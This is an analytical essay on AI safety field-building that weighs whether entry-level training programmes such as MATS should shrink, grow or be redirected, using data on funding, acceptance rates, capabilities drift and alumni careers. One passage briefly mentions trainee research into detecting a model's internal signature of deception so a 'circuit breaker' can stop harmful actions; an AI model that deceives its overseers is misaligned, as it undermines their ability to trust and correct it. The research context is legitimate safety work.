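# Should entry-level AI safety training be cut back or redirected?

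## How people are trained for AI safety work, and what is in dispute

AI safety is the field of research, policy and security work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including global catastrophes. Technical researchers study how AI models behave and look for ways to keep them doing what their developers intend. Governance researchers work on laws, standards and international agreements. Generalists run programmes, operations, hiring or whole organisations. People in the field work for AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, think tanks and university groups.

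AI safety is a small, young field. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. Many of the newcomers came through short programmes outside the degree system: introductory courses, part-time projects, bootcamps and fellowships. Together these make up the field's entry-level training, meaning training for people who have not yet had an AI safety job. Organising such training is a large part of field-building, the work of recruiting, training and connecting people so that more AI safety work gets done. Funders also call this work capacity-building.

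### The usual route

Most people start with an introductory course. The best-known provider is BlueDot Impact, which according to 80,000 Hours has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021 and now has seven staff. It offers courses on subjects including AI strategy, technical alignment and governance. Students work through a set curriculum and discuss it with a facilitator, and the bar for entry is low. Introductory courses like these teach the vocabulary and the main arguments, but students don't usually finish with research they can show an employer.

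That comes with the next step, a part-time project supervised by a mentor, who is an experienced researcher or practitioner. The field-building nonprofit Kairos runs SPAR, a remote program that matches trainees with mentors in technical safety, policy and biosecurity. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* reports that most projects end in a paper and that trainees present their results at a demo day to researchers from established organisations. AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams, each with a project lead. Its tenth edition, from January to April 2025, produced published papers and community resources, and one team worked on growing PauseAI, a campaign to halt AI development.

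The next step is a fellowship, a programme of usually two to six months, often paid, in which a newcomer does a project under a mentor, typically full time. MATS, which began in 2021 as a part-time project of Stanford students, is the largest and the one people on all sides of the dispute tend to argue about. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on independent research with one or more mentors, alongside workshops, talks and office hours, and some then get an extension of six months or more. Applicants fill out a general form and may then face reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentor.

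Other fellowships differ in length and in whom they admit. Pivotal runs for nine weeks in London. Its *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that most fellows complete a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages and that about 70% of recent fellows went on to funded extensions. GovAI, a governance research institute, gives its fellows three months to work on a governance project and accepts both people early in their careers and established professionals who are new to the subject. Astra runs for five months at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and is open to people who want to found an organisation as well as those who want a job in one.

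In the standard picture, people move from a fellowship to a job. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* lists three things a programme can provide to help them get one: skills, career capital (credentials and experience that employers recognise) and contacts.

The steps are less tidy in practice. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post with a grid that sorts programmes by how ready an applicant should be, puts Pivotal and GovAI in the middle tier with SPAR and AI Safety Camp, and programmes such as MATS, Astra and Anthropic's fellowship in the top tier. An AI model helped produce the grid, and its compiler calls the placements "somewhat vibes based". People also skip steps, repeat them, or do several fellowships in a row while they look for work.

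### What programmes pay, and who pays for them

Introductory courses and part-time projects generally don't pay participants. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), an applicant's record of one season, lists SPAR as unpaid and MATS as paid. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) compiles current pay rates for the full-time programmes, and Pivotal publishes its own.

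| Programme | Length | Pay to the fellow | Also covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks | $1,250 a week | $2,000 a week of computing, housing or a housing stipend, meals |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | |
| LASR Labs (London) | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total | Food, office space, travel support |
| Pivotal (London) | 9 weeks | £6,000–8,000 in total | £2,000 for accommodation and travel, at least £2,500 of computing, meals |

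Over twelve weeks, a MATS fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and a $24,000 computing budget, not counting housing, staff or the mentor's time. Astra pays about 50% more per week than MATS. Pivotal pays roughly £670 to £890 a week, which is modest for London, though the accommodation money helps.

Philanthropy pays for most of this, and the largest philanthropic funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its 11-person capacity-building team aims to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes. Asya Bergal, a team member, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Entry-level training must have received a good deal less than that, because the team's biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot and Constellation, but also 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism,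 university groups, a journalism centre and a series of research conferences.

Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a combined total for technical safety research, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, a smaller funder, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). Both funders' totals cover more than training. AI companies have also begun to pay for fellowships, and Anthropic has put more than 200 people through its own programme since early 2025.

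### How hard it is to get in

The most often quoted figure is that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It comes from *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring and training in the field. The figure is based on Żurek's own research, which was unpublished when the review came out.

Other estimates of acceptance rates are higher. Larkin relays figures from a May 2026 guide for applicants: 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes, about 20% for part-time remote ones, and 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship, which drew more than 2,000 applications. yeedrag puts SPAR at about 18% and, based on hearsay, MATS at 5 to 8%. These estimates could be reconciled with Żurek's claim if "many" means the less famous programmes or the most oversubscribed ones, but it isn't obvious that they should be. A cautious estimate of the acceptance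 rate for full-time fellowships might be 1.6 to 10%.

Those odds are per application, but people apply to several programmes at once. Someone who applies to six and gets into one counts as five rejections and one acceptance, so the share of serious applicants who get a place somewhere is higher than any single programme's rate. Żurek also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, so a low rate doesn't prove that every place is full. This suggests that selectors turn some applicants down because they don't meet a standard, as well as because places are limited.

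AI safety jobs also attract many applicants, but the evidence is thinner. 80,000 Hours writes that some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, of whom only a small fraction have what the employer wants. The more precise figure in circulation, 300 to 500 applications per position, comes from a reader's comment on a post by Roman, a trainee field-builder who had mapped the route from first contact to employment. The commenter offered it as a supposition ("if hiring organisations get…") and gave no data, so it should be treated only as a plausible number for a well-advertised opening. The number of applicants also varies a great deal by role. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a policy fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, drew thousands of applications, while the think tank's advertisement for someone to help run the fellowship drew only a few qualified candidates.

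Most of these sources have a stake in the system they describe. Bergal makes grants to training programmes, 80,000 Hours receives money from the same team, and Żurek entered the field through Astra's track for field-builders. Their numbers are still worth using, and are often the only ones available, but their stake is a reason for caution when one of them concludes that training deserves more funding.

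### What fellowships train people in

Garg (December 2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, approached this question as an applicant who had spent months reading project lists. Garg collected the projects and mentor streams published by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, tagged each with its research themes, and treated the result as an indication of where the field is investing in new researchers. The findings begin with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal parts. The method is limited because project lists show what mentors offered, not what trainees learned or what employers wanted.

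The programmes' listings show the range of work trainees do. In one SPAR project from spring 2026, trainees looked for the internal signature of deception in a model, so that a "circuit breaker" could stop a harmful action before the model took it. Trainees in another compared the screening of synthetic DNA orders with older controls on explosives and drug ingredients, and those in a third explored data from repeated surveys about AI. MATS's *Stream overview* for winter 2026 groups mentors under empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building.

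Training covers more than laboratory work on models, but most trainees are in research programmes. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows of any other kind. Clay argues in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* that almost all entry programmes aim at future researchers, even though there is broad agreement that research is not the most neglected career in the field. Exceptions include Tarbell, which trains journalists; the Generator Residency, which takes generalists; and Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, which supports students who organise university groups.

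### The four answers in dispute

Training programmes turn out many more people than the field visibly hires, yet employers say they can't find the people they need. The dispute starts from this mismatch, and there are four proposed answers.

One option is to cut intake, the number of people programmes admit each year, or at least slow its growth. This would reverse the current direction, since MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 in order to expand.

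Another option is to maintain or increase intake and treat graduates who don't find work immediately as a reserve. On this view, the number of current openings shouldn't determine intake, because demand for trained people could jump and training takes time.

Those who would redirect graduates accept roughly the current number of them, but want more to found or run organisations, or to work in government, policy institutes and universities. A research fellowship may or may not be the right preparation for this work.

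The remaining proposal is to redirect some of the money now spent on training newcomers. Its supporters hold that the shortage is of experienced people to supervise juniors and employers able to take them on, and that the money should go toward easing it.

These answers can be combined. In the same year, a funder could freeze the number of research places, open new places for generalists, and spend the remaining money on mentors' salaries. The answers conflict over how to use the next dollar and the next hour of a mentor's time.

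"Cut" is ambiguous because a funder could cut training in different ways, with different effects. Suppose a hypothetical fellowship has 2,000 applicants for 60 places, an acceptance rate of 3%. Halving the places would leave 30 graduates and lower the acceptance rate to 1.5%. Halving recruitment, so that only 1,000 people apply, would still produce 60 graduates and raise the rate to 6%. Cutting places would ease competition for jobs within months but increase competition for training. Cutting recruitment would ease competition for training but may not affect the job market, unless the missing applicants include people who would have won places.

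Where programmes already leave some places empty, cutting places also has less effect than it seems. Removing a place that would have gone unfilled saves a little money and changes nothing else. To do more than that, a cut has to exclude someone the selectors wanted, which frees the mentoring time that person would have received.

Closing whole programmes saves the overhead (staff, offices, a separate selection process) as well as the stipends, but it can leave a city or a subject without any programme. It also takes away second chances. Żurek notes that programmes as similar as Astra and MATS may admit on different criteria, so an applicant rejected by one may suit the other.

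Recruiting less at the introductory stage would affect courses and university groups, and its effects would appear late, since years can pass between someone's first reading group and first job. It would also affect people who would never have applied for a fellowship. Bergal reports that in a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so, 25% named a university group among the four main influences on their careers. Bergal's team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and the survey excluded by design people who joined a group and then went into other work.

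## The argument for slower growth, and the reply from MATS

Opposition to fast growth predates the current crowd of applicants. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who has co-led MATS since late 2022, describes an influential 2022 memo against "mass movement building", or large-scale recruiting into AI safety. He says the concern was that too many newcomers would dilute the quality of the field. Kidd, who admits to an obvious conflict of interest, thinks this caution was a mistake. He points out that the leading AI companies went on to grow two- or threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution.

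The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong, replied to Kidd that the companies' growth had been bad for the world, and that it was a mistake to picture AI safety as a race between the field and the labs. A company also learns fairly soon from whether customers pay if its new staff are useful, whereas AI safety nonprofits get feedback mostly from funders, labs and each other.

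By the spring of 2023 the objections went beyond dilution. Slattery (2023), in *Please help me sense-check my assumptions*, set out a plan for a career in AI safety movement building and offered vouchers for criticism. Yonatan Cale replied that some people thought such work did more harm than good, and that even if they were wrong overall, they had identified a real failure mode. Cale was particularly worried that a programme that measures itself by how many people it brings into the field will look successful whether those people help or do damage. Slattery preferred to fix movement building rather than stop it, for instance by having experts supervise projects. Cale asked how anyone would choose the experts, since some people who call themselves AI safety researchers might be making things worse. Slattery suggested people who had published, received funding or worked at a relevant organisation.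 This doesn't really answer Cale, because someone can do all of those things and still make things worse.

That May, Kidd replied for MATS in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). Kidd accepted that the concerns were real and grouped them into three: that programmes produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, push people into making AI more powerful, and fill the field with naive or deferential thinking.

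### Too few jobs

Kidd's main answer on jobs was that graduates create them as well as take them. Three MATS alumni had already started teams or organisations that hired others: a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and two new organisations, Leap Labs and Apollo Research. Kidd also expected more employers and funders to enter the field as interest in AI rose, and wanted competent safety researchers to be in it early. Two months was often too short to tell who was promising, so MATS offered a four-month extension. Alumni who returned to universities or industry still counted as successes if they did more safety-relevant work there or learned skills that could get them a safety job later.

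Apollo is good evidence for the first of these points. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", although Bergal picked the testimonials to illustrate what training can achieve. The standard for people who leave the field is much less convincing. Almost anyone who spends two months on AI safety research learns something that might help in a later safety job, so a programme could train far more people than the field can employ and still meet this standard.

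Kidd's more recent figures could also support the critics' case. In the 2025 essay, Kidd reports that applications to be a MATS fellow were growing 1.8-fold a year, while "deployed research talent" was growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, applications would grow almost sixfold in three years, while the number of deployed researchers would roughly double. Kidd concludes that the field needs more founders, but a critic could equally conclude that it should attract fewer applicants until there are more employers to hire them.

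### Drift into capabilities work

The charge of drift is more serious. A graduate who can't find a job has used some of the field's money and mentoring, but one who goes into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer, could leave the world worse off than if the programme had never existed.

Kidd's 2023 reply relied mainly on who the trainees were. The median participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Kidd argued that most participants would have ended up working in AI anyway. MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety channels, and asked applicants to engage with hard questions about AI safety and to know the material of an introductory course. It paid more than a typical academic salary but much less than an industry internship, which should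 have put off people who mainly wanted money.

Some of these barriers were already coming down. For the summer 2023 cohort, MATS advertised on Twitter and through a popular YouTube channel about AI safety. One reader told Kidd that the worry was out of date, because everybody now knew AI was the place to go for money or status. Kidd agreed that MATS was unlikely to be adding to the hype, but didn't want to stop selecting for concern about the risks. A programme that offers mentorship from scientists at leading labs will attract people who only want a career at one of those labs.

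Kidd's last argument was that even if some trainees drifted into capabilities work, one more median MATS participant working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. Kidd reasoned that most capabilities researchers worked on things with little bearing on dangerous AI, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. Kidd later put the break-even point closer to 1 to 100, while adding that 1 to 10 wasn't crazy, and reported that about eight MATS alumni worked in safety for every one in capabilities.

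The 8 to 1 ratio compares the number of alumni in safety with the number in capabilities, while the 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100 ratios are guesses about how many capabilities researchers one safety researcher can offset. Of 90 alumni, 80 would be in safety and 10 in capabilities. If one safety researcher offsets five capabilities researchers, the 10 who moved into capabilities cancel the work of two of the 80, which leaves a net gain of 78 safety researchers. The same calculation gives the highest share of graduates who could move into capabilities before the programme did net harm.

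| Capabilities researchers offset by one safety researcher | Share of graduates who could drift before the programme did net harm | Net gain from 80 in safety and 10 in capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 78 |
| 10 | 91% | 79 |
| 100 | 99% | 79.9 |

Kidd's change of mind from 10 to 100 hardly matters, because on any of these figures drift cancels less than 3% of MATS's benefit. MATS would break even at 8 to 1 only if each capabilities researcher undid the work of eight safety researchers, which is 40 times the harm in Kidd's most cautious estimate.

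The calculation assumes that MATS caused all 90 careers, which it surely didn't. Suppose, to be harsh, that 70 of the 80 safety researchers would have gone into safety without MATS, and that none of the 10 capabilities researchers would have gone into capabilities without it. Then MATS added 10 people to each side. It still does more good than harm if a safety researcher offsets more than one capabilities researcher, but the comfortable margin is gone, and the result depends on that ratio, which nobody has measured. The correction can also favour MATS. If someone who would otherwise have spent a career on capabilities works on safety instead, the programme has added one person to safety and removed one from capabilities.

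A bigger problem is that the comparison uses the median capabilities researcher, who may well be making image generators. A MATS graduate who drifts might join a frontier lab (one of the few companies that build the most advanced models), where the work bears directly on how fast AI advances. Kidd estimates that about 2% of alumni do capabilities work at frontier labs and about 80% work on safety. (If the 8 to 1 ratio is also right, about 10% are in capabilities roles of some kind, mostly outside those labs.) For the 2% to cancel the 80%, each of them would have to cancel 40 safety researchers. At Kidd's original offset of five, each would have to do as much harm as 200 median capabilities researchers. This seems unlikely for an ordinary employee, but it isn't absurd for someone who makes an important discovery or starts a company.

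People also disagree about who counts as working on safety. Kidd's figures imply that about 22% of all alumni work on safety at for-profit companies. Habryka thinks that safety researchers at frontier labs have come under pressure to understate how hard and dangerous the problem is, and that growing the field mostly means "shoveling talent" into those labs. If all of that 22% were counted as working on capabilities, which is too harsh because some of those companies aren't frontier labs, the split would be 58 in safety to 24 in capabilities. At an offset of five, MATS would still do much more good than harm. But someone who holds Habryka's view would probably reject the offset too, since it assumes that a typical safety researcher does a lot of good. Another commenter raised a more practical objection, asking why charities should pay to train recruits for some of the richest companies in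 the world if money for AI safety is scarce.

### Does it help that so few people work on safety?

A high offset makes most sense if there are far fewer safety researchers than capabilities researchers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives a rough guess of 100,000 machine-learning capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers worldwide. One more person would increase the number of alignment researchers by a third of a percent, and the number of capabilities researchers by a thousandth of a percent. If what matters is proportional growth, a new safety researcher counts for about 333 new capabilities researchers. On those numbers, even a programme that sent 50 graduates into each field would improve matters, because it would lower the ratio of capabilities to alignment researchers from 333:1 to 286:1.

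This advantage shrinks as safety grows, and by 2025 the field had more than a thousand people in it. The argument also assumes that the ratio is what matters. If the main danger is that powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it, time matters too, and adding people can't speed up some research. If ten graduates go into safety research and an eleventh joins a frontier lab and brings powerful AI a month closer, the ten may not make up for the lost month.

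In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, a memo written three days after the reply to the critics, Kidd (2023) argued that if timelines are short, existing teams may not have enough time to work through the problems one after another. Kidd therefore wanted the field to pursue many approaches at once, preferably ones that would fail for different reasons, especially as the field had no agreed theory to build on yet. Kidd added that new funders were looking for people to lead organisations and might pick worse candidates if the field couldn't supply good ones. In the 2023 exchange, Kidd also accepted that if there is more time, slower and more careful research makes sense, because rapid growth carries the risks the critics describe. Much of the disagreement about intake therefore comes from different views about timelines.

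### The recruiter whose clearest success went to OpenAI

The best-known kind of evidence for drift is anecdotal, and one example comes from a comment on Kidd's essay. Between 2018 and 2020, the commenter helped MIRI recruit at AIRCS, a series of workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. The participant whom the commenter most obviously influenced arrived with little interest in AI safety and left having decided to work on it. A few months later, that person quit a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still doing it in 2025.

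The commenter called this a "paradoxical impact", by analogy with drugs that do the opposite of what the doctor intended, but still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. The commenter's point was that a recruiter can have an enormous effect by changing someone's career in a few conversations, but after so little contact barely knows the person and can't control what happens next. The people who are easiest to persuade may also be the most confused, and it may be easier to make AI risk worse than better.

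One case can't show how often drift happens, especially one the recruiter chose for being memorable. But it does show a route to drift that Kidd's 2023 defence doesn't cover. Kidd argued that MATS trainees were already heading for careers in AI, but this participant wasn't. MATS should produce few cases like this because it mostly admits people with a technical background. Introductory courses and university groups meet people much earlier, and can lead someone to work in AI who otherwise never would have. If drift is a reason to cut anything, it looks like a better reason to be careful at that stage than to close places at MATS.

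Kidd answered with the 2% estimate and added that very few alumni worked at OpenAI in any role. But Kidd also took a lesson from the story, which is that joining some of the companies MATS alumni choose now may come to look like a mistake too, since OpenAI didn't yet have a bad name among safety researchers when AIRCS was running. Kidd concluded that the field has to grow to have a chance of solving the problem in time, and that some of the people it trains will end up doing counterproductive work. The recruiter said that, in Kidd's position, they would find the share of alumni working for companies very alarming, but made no claim about whether MATS was good or bad overall.

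The same worry is much harder to dismiss when it concerns founders. Habryka asked whether the central examples of founders in AI safety weren't the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. If the leading labs did grow out of efforts to spread concern about AI, then counting alumni misses most of what matters, because one founder of a frontier lab could outweigh hundreds of ordinary safety careers. An anonymous respondent to Slattery's LessWrong post, *Please help me sense check my assumptions*, took a similar view of the older movement, writing that the net effects of spreading MIRI's ideas seemed "squarely negative". Kidd told Habryka that the central examples of successful founders were organisations such as Redwood, METR and Apollo, but this doesn't address the concern about the failures.

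It's also hard to know what the world would have looked like otherwise. People were going to build powerful AI at some point whether or not anybody ran workshops about its dangers. Another commenter in the same discussion couldn't imagine the world surviving if nobody had made the problem known, and expected early attempts to help with such a confusing problem to go wrong often. That seems right to me, but it is a better argument for telling people about the risk than for recruiting them quickly.

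Bergal defends capacity-building more generally, while accepting that it can do harm by misrepresenting ideas to the public, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or giving power to people who go on to make things worse. Bergal's best guess is that the good has substantially outweighed the harm, even counting the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was a major donor to these causes. Bergal mentions having heard arguments that whole classes of this work did disproportionate harm, but mostly leaves them aside and advises sceptics to judge particular projects for particular groups of people. That is sensible advice for a grantmaker, but it doesn't answer the argument about the labs, where a few people may account for most of the harm and nobody could have picked them out in advance.

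### Diluted thinking

Kidd's 2023 reply described how MATS tried to stop participants from simply adopting their mentors' opinions. A month into the in-person programme, each participant had to write a plan that named the threat they were addressing, explained how the project would help and set deadlines. MATS invited speakers who disagreed with each other and mixed people from different research groups in housing and discussions. It told participants to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn a mentor's view of the problem without taking it on trust. Several participants had switched mentors when their interests changed.

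These measures address deference but not naivety, the other half of the charge. A commenter pointed out that reducing deference can increase naivety, because beginners who rely on each other instead of learning from experienced people can develop naive views. Kidd agreed that mentorship was essential and said that MATS generally didn't accept people without a mentor.

Naivety is probably a bigger risk before people reach MATS. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes the growth of university clubs, retreats and workshops in 2022 and 2023, and notes that many organisers weren't experts in AI safety or machine learning. Organisers who want people to start contributing have an incentive to worry less about whether the arguments are sound.

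In 2025 Kidd claimed not to understand the fear of dilution. Kidd argued that selective programmes and grantmakers can turn away weak candidates brought in by outreach, forums can moderate their posts, and funders can slow growth later as a last resort. A commenter replied by citing "Eternal September", the period from 1993 when new users joined the Usenet discussion boards faster than existing users could teach them the customs. The commenter added that filtering takes up skilled people's time and loses some good candidates, and that beginners need strong peers well before they reach a selective programme. Habryka objected that some rejected people stay, come to see the field as withholding something they deserve, and work to weaken its judgement so that they can get in. Kidd hadn't felt much pressure of this kind at MATS, and said that its bar had risen with every programme for four years.

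### The dispute over MATS cohorts

That last claim astonished Habryka, who found it "very very obvious" that the median MATS participant had become weaker over the last few cohorts. Habryka said that by the end of the programme, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, and they lost interest when the discussion turned to strategy. In Habryka's view, they might be better machine-learning researchers but were worse contributors to the field.

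Kidd replied that MATS had become more selective about both participants and mentors. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. It accepted all prospective mentors in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026. Kidd said that mentors' ratings of participants, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, had consistently improved, but had no plots ready to show. Kidd, drawing on personal experience, rejected the claim about half the participants, but agreed that the average one now spent much more time on experiments than on reading about strategy, and thought this was good.

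Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts took a position between the two sides, guessing that quality had gone down slightly. They recalled fewer very impressive people in the eighth cohort, but also fewer very incompetent ones. A few people in the eighth cohort seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. This is only one person's memory of two cohorts, but it fits a selection process that has become better at excluding weak candidates without becoming better at finding exceptional ones.

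Part of the disagreement was about what quality means. Habryka suspected that ratings had gone up because MATS had taken on more mentors who wanted only machine-learning skill, and asked whether anyone had broken the ratings down by mentor. Kidd basically agreed, saying that more and more mentors cared mainly about carrying out research well, but Kidd saw that as a good thing. One MATS mentor disagreed with both. This mentor cared less about whether researchers worried about existential risk than about whether they wanted to understand intelligence deeply, and found most projects at a recent MATS poster session shallow.

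### Why the acceptance rate can't settle it

An acceptance rate falls when more people apply, whoever they are. Suppose a programme has 100 places and 300 applicants, of whom 200 have thought about AI risk for years. If its admissions test is unrelated to that experience, about 67 of the people it admits will be from this group. Three years later, 2,300 people apply for the same 100 places, which lowers the acceptance rate to 4.3%, and 400 of them have thought about AI risk for years. Even if the test now slightly favours this group, so that 5% of them get in compared with 4.2% of everyone else, they get only 20 places. The programme has become far more selective and its test scores have probably gone up, but the share of its participants who have thought about AI risk for years has fallen from two-thirds to a fifth. A commenter suggested that something like this had happened at MATS, because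 many of the people with a long-standing interest had already attended the early cohorts.

Applicants also learn what the test rewards, an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. A few weeks of practice on coding problems won't often decide who gets in when a programme takes one applicant in three, but it easily can when the programme takes one in 23, because many good candidates are then close to the line. Applicants can practise coding and writing a convincing paragraph about existential risk. Good judgement about which research matters is harder to practise and to test, so it counts for less as the competition gets tougher.

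Habryka therefore told Kidd that a falling acceptance rate was "kind of the premise of the conversation", and that a rising one would have been evidence against Habryka's own view. Kidd's view also predicts a falling rate, so the fall from 33% to 4.3% is very weak evidence for either view over the other. The coding scores have the same weakness. Mentors' ratings are better evidence, because a mentor watches someone work for weeks, but they can't show a trend if the mentors and their tastes have changed. Kidd also offered to bet that MATS participants have more research impact on average than participants in SPAR, which had admitted about 300 people to its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Habryka didn't dispute that MATS participants have more impact, since selection can be getting worse and still be much better than none.

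Other fields cope with applicants who game the process. One commenter, who also works in field-building, gave investment banks, consultancies and trading firms as examples, but noted that in AI safety it is harder to tell whether someone is doing useful work or only looking good. As an easy check, the former participant suggested having applicants answer basic questions without internet access, such as why training might lead an AI system to seek power. Applicants would soon prepare for that too, but they would at least have to learn the argument.

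If Habryka is right about the cohorts, it doesn't follow that MATS should admit fewer people. With fewer places, preparation would matter even more, and those admitted would be the highest scorers on the same test. Slower recruitment would reduce the pressure to prepare, and choosing different mentors would change what the test selects for.

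## What graduates go on to do, and how many the field can hire

Cutting places makes the most sense if the field can't employ the people it already trains. The evidence on this conflicts. In alumni surveys, about 80% work in AI safety, but the field's headcount implies that it has openings each year for fewer than one in five of the people now finishing fellowships.

### Where alumni end up

Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* is the widest survey of alumni. Clay searched LinkedIn by hand and collected 647 profiles of past and current participants in nine fellowships. Clay chose programmes that could plausibly lead straight to a job. MATS accounts for 218 of the profiles and GovAI for 118. The others come from Pivotal, Tarbell, the research fellowships ERA, PIBBSS and Apart, the IAPS policy fellowship and Talos, which tries to place people in governance jobs.

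About 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay calls this result "directional", and it deserves no more weight than that because Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract people's jobs and relying on personal judgement to decide which jobs counted as AI safety.

The data on repeat fellowships needed less judgement. Of the 647 people, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 had done one afterwards.

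| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before or after | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 11.1% |

Clay highlights the figures of about 30% for ERA and Talos, but these include people who came from another fellowship. The relevant figure for the job market is the share who went on to another one, which is about 20% at both (17 people from ERA and 12 from Talos). Clay thought even the overall 11% looked inefficient, since none of the nine fellowships is meant to be much more senior than the rest. Kidd replied that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared this to undergraduates doing several internships. The comparison is fair for someone trying out a second subject, but less so for someone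 who applied for a second fellowship because nobody had offered them a job.

The dataset's main weakness is that it includes only alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay estimates is between a third and a half of the total. MATS had 446 alumni by January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Kidd, so Clay found about half of them. One commenter suspected that people who had left the field were more likely to drop MATS from their profiles. Some senior people might instead remove it to avoid cold messages, but the commenter thought this explanation less likely.

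### What MATS reports about its alumni

MATS (2024) surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, or on methods for controlling systems that may not be aligned. This is close to the 80% that MATS now reports for everyone who took part before 2025.

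The 78% combines the 49% of respondents who had a job or internship and the 29% who were doing research independently. So only about half had an employer in the field, and some of those were interns.

It's also unclear what happened to the people who didn't reply. If none of them were working on alignment, the true figure for all alumni would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. People who are doing well are usually more willing to answer a survey about their careers. MATS (2026), an analysis of a later survey with 123 replies, warns that the replies come disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

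MATS surveyed its alumni to estimate its counterfactual effect, meaning the difference it made compared with what they would have done otherwise. It asked the 68% who had published alignment research, most often a post on LessWrong, how the programme had contributed. Of those who responded, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. When asked about job applications, only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. About half said it had improved their skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials an employer could recognise.

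These answers don't show how many people MATS brought into the field. The 78% combines "possibly" with "probably", so it could consist mostly of people who weren't sure, and it concerns a publication rather than a career. For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes, audited 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

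Thomas-Walters was most struck by another result from the MATS survey, that 30% of alumni would have taken part without any stipend. People that motivated might well have gone into alignment research anyway, in which case their success may reflect MATS's ability to pick them rather than its training. But being willing to work for free doesn't get someone a mentor. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they might have done instead, allowing several answers, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said the same research with one. This suggests that a good share would have tried to do alignment research without MATS, many of them without a mentor.

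Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to find people who would never have got there. Kidd also said that an updated impact analysis was under way. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. If timelines are short, gaining six months could matter a lot.

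But speed only helps the field if jobs are available. Suppose a MATS graduate gets a job at Apollo, and the runner-up, who is almost as good, trained somewhere else. MATS can count a placement, but the field has gained only the small difference between the two candidates. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person wouldn't otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would have filled the role. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on the second condition, which depends on how many jobs there are.

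### An estimate of yearly openings

The best public headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which lists AI safety organisations and estimates the full-time staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. It estimates that the field has about 600 technical staff, growing 21% a year, and about 500 non-technical staff, growing about 30% a year.

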